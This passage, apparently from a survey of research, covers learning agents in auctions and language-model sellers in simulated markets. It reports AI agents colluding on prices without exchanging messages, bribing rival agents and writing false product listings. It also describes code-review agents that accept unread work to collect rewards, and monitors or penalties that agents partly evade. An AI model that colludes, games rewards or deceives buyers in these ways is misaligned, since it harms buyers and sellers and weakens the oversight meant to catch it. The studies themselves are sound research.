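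The seller wouldn't want to use this auction every time, since it often sells to the wrong bidder or to nobody. But if the seller uses it occasionally and otherwise holds a second-price auction, bidding truthfully is still strictly better on average. Mean-based learners then learn to bid truthfully regardless of their relative learning rates. The most a user could gain by misreporting to its agent also shrinks towards zero, because the other agents learn to bid the values their own users reported, whatever the misreporting user says.

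Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that this guarantee extends to any agent that learns to avoid actions that did worse than some other action in almost every past round. This includes the standard form of multiplicative weights with a decreasing learning rate, and all learners with low swap regret. When such agents play each other, they almost never use strictly dominated actions. In a strictly incentive-compatible auction, every false bid is strictly dominated, so these agents become truthful if they judge bids by expected reward. In an ordinary second-price auction, a false bid often earns the same as a truthful one, so the theorem does not guarantee truthfulness.

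Nisan and Zerah's result does not cover Q-learners that value future rewards. In pricing games, these agents can learn to give up the immediate gain from a price cut because it leads to low profits later. A bidder with the same foresight could keep its bids low to avoid provoking its rival.

### What randomness costs the seller

Suppose the seller uses the random auction for a share *q* of *T* auctions. If *q* is small, the agents take a long time to become truthful. If it is large, the seller continues to lose money on random sales. With standard learning rates, and leaving out constants, the total loss is about

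√*T*/*q* + *qT*.

The first term is the revenue lost while the agents learn, and the second is the cost of the random auctions. The total is smallest when *q* is *T*^(−1/4), which makes the loss proportional to *T*^(3/4). Aggarwal and colleagues proved that no truthful auction can do substantially better if the seller has to use the same rules throughout.

A seller who can change the rules once loses much less. It uses only the random auction until the agents have become truthful, then switches permanently to the second-price auction. Its loss is roughly proportional to √*T*. Over a million auctions, again leaving out constants, the formulas give a loss of about 1,000 for the seller who switches and 32,000 for the one who doesn't. The seller has to choose the date of the switch in advance, so that bidders can't influence it.

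### Paying a rival's agent

So far the agents have had no way to pay each other. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each user can tell its agent to pay another agent after certain outcomes. The users choose these payment policies in advance, and the agents then learn from rewards that include the payments.

Kolumbus and colleagues begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which two no-regret learners both learn to defect, the selfish choice, and each earn 1/3 a round. If only the second agent cooperates, the first earns 2 and the second earns nothing. If the first user promises to pay the second agent 0.34 whenever it cooperates, cooperation earns that agent slightly more than defection, so it learns to cooperate. The first user then gets 1.66 after the payment, and the second gets 0.34.

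The second user might try to bribe the first agent in return. To prevent this, the first user also promises the second agent a very large payment if the first agent ever cooperates. The first agent learns never to cooperate, so the first user never has to pay in the long run. Neither user can then gain more than a tiny amount by changing their policy.

The same method can ruin a second-price auction. Suppose the station is worth 1 to A and 0.6 to B. A's user adopts two rules:

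- If A's agent bids 1 and B's agent bids 0, A pays B 0.01.
- If A's agent bids anything other than 1, A pays B 5.

A's agent learns to always bid 1. B's agent can then earn 0.01 by bidding 0, earn nothing with any other losing bid, or lose 0.4 by outbidding A. It learns to bid 0, so A wins the station for free and keeps 0.99. The seller receives no revenue, except any that comes in while the agents are learning.

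Such a small bribe works because B earned the same from all its losing bids, so any payment could make it prefer one over the others.

This is collusion in the full sense. A gains by paying because B's agent responds, both firms do better than they would by bidding truthfully, and the seller loses. It requires no agreement and no action from B's user.

Kolumbus and colleagues proved that if a single bidder has the highest value, users without payment policies always have a reason to introduce one, and some approximate equilibrium leaves the seller with no revenue in the long run. This holds for any number of bidders and any no-regret agents. The theorem doesn't show that every equilibrium leaves the seller with no revenue.

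First-price auctions are also vulnerable, but a bribe costs more. If B's agent bids 0, A's agent starts bidding low too. B's agent could then win cheaply by raising its bid, so A has to compensate B for not doing this. If A pays B only for bidding 0, the best payment is half of B's value, or 0.3 here.

| Auction | A's average gain | B's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either format, A wins at B's value | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
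| Second-price, with A paying B 0.01 for bidding 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First-price, with A paying B 0.30 for bidding 0 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the last case, B wins about 22 per cent of the time, so some of the station's potential value is lost. The theorem for first-price auctions applies to mean-based no-regret agents. With any number of bidders, at least one user gains by introducing payments. With two bidders, every equilibrium of the payment policies leaves both users better off and the seller worse off than without payments.

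Adding a few random auctions would give a second-price seller little protection against collusion. This follows from the formulas above, though neither paper examines the combination. If 3 per cent of auctions are random, B loses about 0.003 per auction by bidding 0 instead of 0.6, while A saves about 0.58 and can easily compensate B.

| Problem | What happens | Effect of making truth strictly better |
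|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn the truth | The losing agent can't tell which bid is right | Mean-based agents eventually become truthful |
| Misreporting to one's own agent | A user gives its agent a false value to influence the other agent | The gain from lying approaches zero |
| Collusion through payments | One user rewards another agent for bidding low | A larger bribe may be enough to restore the collusion |

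The results on payments assume that users know each other's values, whereas members of an ordinary bidding ring must give each other a reason to reveal them. The results also require that users keep their policies fixed long enough for the agents to learn, and that nobody collects extra payments by bidding under several names. Kolumbus and colleagues don't explain how users would find an equilibrium. But a user can gain by introducing payments even if nobody else does.

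### When payments make everyone better off

The same kind of payment can be useful when it leaves no outsider worse off. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, it raised the users' combined reward from 2/3 to 2. In a second equilibrium, where the other user paid, the combined reward rose only to 1.

Payments could also help the two cars at the junction, which both sped up and earned 1 each. The first car's user can pay the second car slightly more than 1 for slowing down. The first car then keeps almost 2 of the 3 it earns, and the second earns slightly more than before. Their total rises from 2 to 3, though it would be 4 if both slowed down.

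Sometimes agents settle on a worse outcome even though the best outcome for the group is also an equilibrium. Kolumbus and colleagues proved that at least one user then gains by paying the others' agents to move to the best equilibrium. The long-run cost is close to zero because no agent has a reason to leave that equilibrium once they reach it.

With two users, neither is worse off in any equilibrium of the payment policies than they would be without payments, because each can cancel the other's payments by returning them. A third user may have no profitable way to stop payments between the other two, even if those payments harm it.

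## Collusion and honesty among language-model agents in markets

Learning bidders can drive an auction's revenue to zero if their users pay each other's agents. Sellers that set prices may be able to collude without payments or messages, because each can see what the others charge. Sellers that run on language models can also follow written instructions, keep notes on past rounds and, if the market allows it, talk to their rivals.

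### Pricing programs before language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on pricing programs. Two Q-learning programs sold competing products, each choosing among 15 prices in every period. They exchanged no messages and remembered only the last pair of prices. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. If one program cut its price, the other did too, which made undercutting unprofitable, and both then slowly returned to the high price.

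The programs needed about a million periods to learn this, which is more than a century if prices change hourly. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested newer learning programs in the same kind of market and cut the time to about 50,000 periods, or six years. In 36 per cent of Frick's tests, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where punishment did not support the high prices, a price cut typically gained only hundredths of a per cent.

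Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that such punishments sustain. But Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, proved that high prices can also arise when neither seller threatens the other and both pursue their own revenue. One seller uses a no-regret learner, and the other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what its rival does.

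Suppose two sellers, one of them a learner, offer a product that costs nothing to make. Buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The second seller charges 1 37 per cent of the time and less otherwise, so that its price is above *p* with probability 0.37/*p* for any *p* between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns *p* × 0.37/*p* = 0.37 on average whatever price *p* it charges in that range, and a slight change to the distribution makes it prefer a price just below 1. The second seller undercuts that price 63 per cent of the time and also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero.

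A ban on retaliation would not prevent this, because the second seller never reacts to anything. So a high price alone doesn't show that sellers are threatening each other.

### Sellers that can talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether messages between sellers raise prices. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 100 to a buyer and cost a seller 80, and each agent could trade one lot per round. Using GPT-4.1, the researchers ran ten sessions in which each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, and ten without messages. Further sessions added either a monitor or a note from the chief executive threatening to shut down sellers that didn't keep their margins up.

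| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and a monitor | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, a monitor and pressure for profit | 96.16 | 450 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the channel. With messages, sellers' asking prices were higher and more alike. A language model that scored their private reasoning also found more intent to coordinate. But the average trade price rose by less than 3, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two conditions overlap.

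The sellers also earned less on average when they could talk, even though they tried to collude. The averages imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so the sellers seem to have lost many sales by setting their prices too high.

The market is also a poor test. Agrawal and colleagues take 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of 80 and the buyers' value of 100. But there are equal numbers of buyers and sellers, each limited to one lot, so everyone could trade at any price in that range. A seller whose lot will sell anyway gains nothing by undercutting, so competition does not move the price towards 90.

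### Sellers that see only prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave sellers no way to talk to each other. Most ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and set prices for up to 1,000 periods. Each unit cost 1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit, was 1.92. The sellers did not know how demand worked, but they could see their own results from up to 100 past periods and, in most conditions, their rivals' past prices.

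The researchers expected patience and data to matter because both affect the threat of punishment. Suppose each seller earns 4 per period at a high price and 3 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the high price earns 6 once, and then the price stays at the competitive level for good. Undercutting therefore gains the seller 2 now and loses it 1 in every later period. This is unprofitable if the seller values profit in the next period at least two thirds as much as profit now. If the rival notices only half of all price cuts, the threshold rises to four fifths.

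Patient sellers were told to value each period's profit at 95 per cent of the previous period's, and impatient sellers were told to consider only the current period. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Markup over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
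| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Differences in patience and data lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The seller with the larger model set a steady price, and the seller with the smaller, 14-billion-parameter model eventually followed it. They took more than twice as long to settle as two equal sellers. When a Q-learning program replaced one of the language models, prices never settled and ended only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level.

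The markups given here for three, four and five sellers differ from the published 36, 11 and 3 per cent because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with a competitive price of 1.47. By their own demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join the market, so five sellers were further from full competition than the published 3 per cent suggests. Three sellers settled on exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Adding a third seller therefore left buyers worse off, and prices fell only when a fourth and fifth joined.

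Higher prices do not always mean more successful collusion. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the same formula, each would earn only about 7 per cent more than under competition, compared with 47 per cent more at a price of 1.80. Keppo and colleagues judged collusion by whether prices were stable and high, so their results do not establish that threats kept prices high.

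In these experiments, people wrote the sellers' instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model improve them. After each batch of simulated markets with two sellers, the model read the records and revised a page of general advice for both. The sellers exchanged no messages, and the model was told not to use the advice as a secret channel.

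The sellers charged more than the competitive price before they had advice. After three revisions, their prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03), but their total profit did not change significantly. The new behaviour carried over to markets with different demand. The advice told sellers to keep a stable discount relative to each other and to avoid ties.

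Both sellers received the same advice, as if two rivals had hired the same consultant. Sellers that improved their instructions separately might end up with incompatible ones.

### When the reward stops or a partner leaves

If collusion depends on a reward, removing the reward should end it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this outside a market, with pairs of agents that checked each other's code. The task came from Shi, Zhang and Yang's *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). The rules allowed an agent to accept work only after reading the complete log, but the message limit was too small to send it. Each correct verdict earned 10 points, and most work was good, so an agent that accepted work without reading the log usually earned the points.

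Once both agents had accepted in two rounds, Cahyono saved their history and continued it under different conditions. Cahyono used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
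| The reward stops and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The reward stops and a new agent replaces one of them | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was a weak deterrent. If 90% of the work is good, accepting without the log earns −1 on average and rejecting earns 1, so an agent that keeps accepting without the log earns only 2 points less than one that rejects.

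The last row is misleading by itself. The new agent always rejected, but the remaining agent kept accepting unread work in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts for the three models. This looks more like a habit than an agreement, because the remaining agent continued even though its new partner did not reciprocate. Pairs that had explicitly agreed in their messages to relax the rule persisted no more than pairs that had not. In a side test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether the complete log had arrived. They truthfully said no in all 60 answers, although their partners lost 10 points each time as a result.

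If the reward continued, the newcomer often began accepting too. Both agents were soon accepting in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always began accepting, whether or not one agent was experienced. Acceptance also resumed in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer was a different model.

Deleting past messages from the agents' memory ended joint acceptance in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45 per cent in Gemini and had no effect in DeepSeek. The most reliable remedy was lifting the message limit, which let the agents read the logs. They then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had made faulty.

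Cahyono also tried to repeat the test with GPT-6-Luna in two simulated markets, but new sellers did not start out competitive. In a market with two sellers, newcomers opened above the monopoly price, near the highest price they had seen mentioned. In a double auction like Agrawal and colleagues', sellers without any memory copied the last public price. It is therefore unclear whether collusion over prices is as persistent as the habit of accepting unread work.

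### Honest product descriptions

Sellers can also mislead buyers about their products. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied competing language-model sellers that wrote product listings. Each seller knew some of its product's true features and could add others, true or false. The platform could not check these claims and saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake.

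Telling sellers to be honest did not reliably make them honest. Under pressure to win sales, between 43 and 93 per cent of the features they added were false, depending on the model and on which of six instructions it received. Four language models acting as buyers preferred a listing with invented features at least 80 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty based on complaints. A seller's reputation *r* lies between 0 and 1 and recovers slowly over time. If its complaint rate is *D*, it loses

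*c* × (1 + 3.6*r*) × max(0, *D* − 0.075).

The constant *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The rule ignores complaint rates up to 7.5 per cent, so honest sellers aren't penalized for the roughly 5 per cent of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. At a complaint rate of 17.5 per cent, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c* and one with half that reputation loses 0.28*c*. Trusted sellers lose more because the researchers assumed that buyers scrutinize them less, so each complaint is a sign of more deception. The researchers did not measure how large this effect is.

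The penalty protected buyers partly by reducing the sales of dishonest sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty that also counted mistaken complaints. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when they also received a short note after each loss of reputation. The note suggested that they reconsider whatever might have caused the loss, without mentioning honesty. When sellers also remembered the lesson in later rounds, the share of false additions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

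Someone has to show the seller this note. A platform could send it as a notice, but an owner who profits from false claims might filter it out.

Yang and colleagues did not test coalitions and left colluding sellers for future work. Unlike peer comparison in training, the penalty does not reward sellers for matching each other, so they can't profit from agreement alone. But they could still escape the penalty if the platform doesn't know how often satisfied buyers complain. In that case, it estimates this rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints and tolerates rates up to one and a half times as high, which works only while enough sellers are nearly honest. If every seller lied enough to bring its complaint rate to 15 per cent, the platform would tolerate 22.5 per cent and punish nobody.

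### Remedies and their measured effects

Agrawal and colleagues combine their monitor with a limit on messages. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written ban on collusion with enforced penalties. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) tests deposits that agents lose if they collude. Its agents control robots or simulated bodies instead of selling in a market. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) works out how far one independent seller can lower a high price.

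| Failure | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers use messages to coordinate prices | A warning, a monitor and a message limit | Average price fell from 90.52 to 86.24, but not when sellers were under pressure for profit |
| Two firms divide a market between them | A written ban in the firms' instructions | Severe cases fell from 50% to 44% of runs |
| Two firms divide a market between them | Warnings, fines and suspensions | Severe cases fell from 50% to 6% of runs |
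| Agents collude because it pays better than honesty | A large deposit that colluders lose | Collusion fell from 100% to nearly zero in most scenarios |
| All sellers keep their prices high | One seller switches to a no-regret strategy | In theory, the average price falls to at most 52% of the maximum with five sellers |

**Message limits.** The sellers knew that a monitor was reading their messages. If it found clear collusion, they could send messages of at most five characters for the rest of the session. Some kept trying to coordinate within the limit. The experiment tested the warning, the monitor and the limit together, so it does not show the effect of the limit alone. Pressure from the chief executive cancelled the benefit of all three.

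**Written and enforced rules.** In a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms run by language-model agents chose how much of two products to make, without exchanging messages. They could collude by each taking over one product. In the enforced version, a program monitored the public sales data and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, then suspensions. To deter collusion, the expected penalty must exceed the gain. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the program catches half of all cases, the penalty must be more than 200.

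The firms sometimes broke the rules even though they knew them. The program took action in 81 of 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. It fined firms for the same kinds of specialization and market concentration that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms might have learned to keep those measures low without competing harder in other ways. Their profits fell by 16 per cent, partly because of the fines.

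Written bans on collusion have had contradictory results. Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid collusion cut two patient GPT-5-mini sellers' price from 2.31 to 1.04, almost to cost. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, a written ban worsened collusion on average between two firms running the same model. The markets and the wording differed, so a ban that works in one setting may fail in another. An owner also has little reason to add an instruction that removes nearly all profit.

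In *Breaking the Secret*, every agent colluded when there was no deposit, which is unsurprising because collusion then always paid better than honesty. A deposit of 2,000 or more nearly eliminated collusion in most scenarios where the models' answers contained little randomness. More random answers required larger deposits. Deposits also require someone who can detect collusion and decide who loses the money.

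Collina and colleagues had in mind an independent seller who sets prices by hand while the other sellers use AI agents. They assumed that the cheapest seller serves the whole market and that the agents' strategies started in equilibrium. A seller that switches to a no-regret strategy earns at least a certain share of the market's total revenue, however many rivals it has. But in equilibrium the switch can't raise its earnings, and in a large market a typical seller earned little to begin with. The market's total revenue after the switch must therefore be small.

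If *N* sellers compete and one with no more than the median profit switches, the average price is at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N* of the maximum. This limit is 33 per cent for ten sellers but 85 per cent for two, so it offers little protection in small markets, where collusion is easiest. Five independent sellers would bring the price down to at most 9 per cent, whatever the others did. If the AI agents can tell who has switched and adapt their strategies, a single independent seller may have no effect on the price, which can stay high in a market of any size.

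### From simulated markets to real ones

The experiments show that language-model sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages when there are few of them and demand is simple. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in business. The simulated sellers had no human manager to overrule them, and most conditions had only five to ten runs. Most of the models also date from 2025 or earlier, and results varied widely even among those.

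Keppo and colleagues judged that language-model pricing was too new for public data to show its effects at scale. They mention two examples, neither of which is evidence of collusion. Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop in Project Vend, and Delta Air Lines announced that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares.

Field evidence on older pricing software comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which Frick describes. When nearby competitors had all adopted pricing algorithms, their average margins rose by almost a third. A station that adopted one alone saw no significant change. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that dissimilar sellers collude less, though Assad and colleagues could not observe how the programs reached their prices.

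The German margins took about two years to rise. Language models could be much faster because they start with some information about pricing. Keppo and colleagues' two patient sellers met the test for stable prices after 195 periods on average, or about eight days if prices changed every hour.
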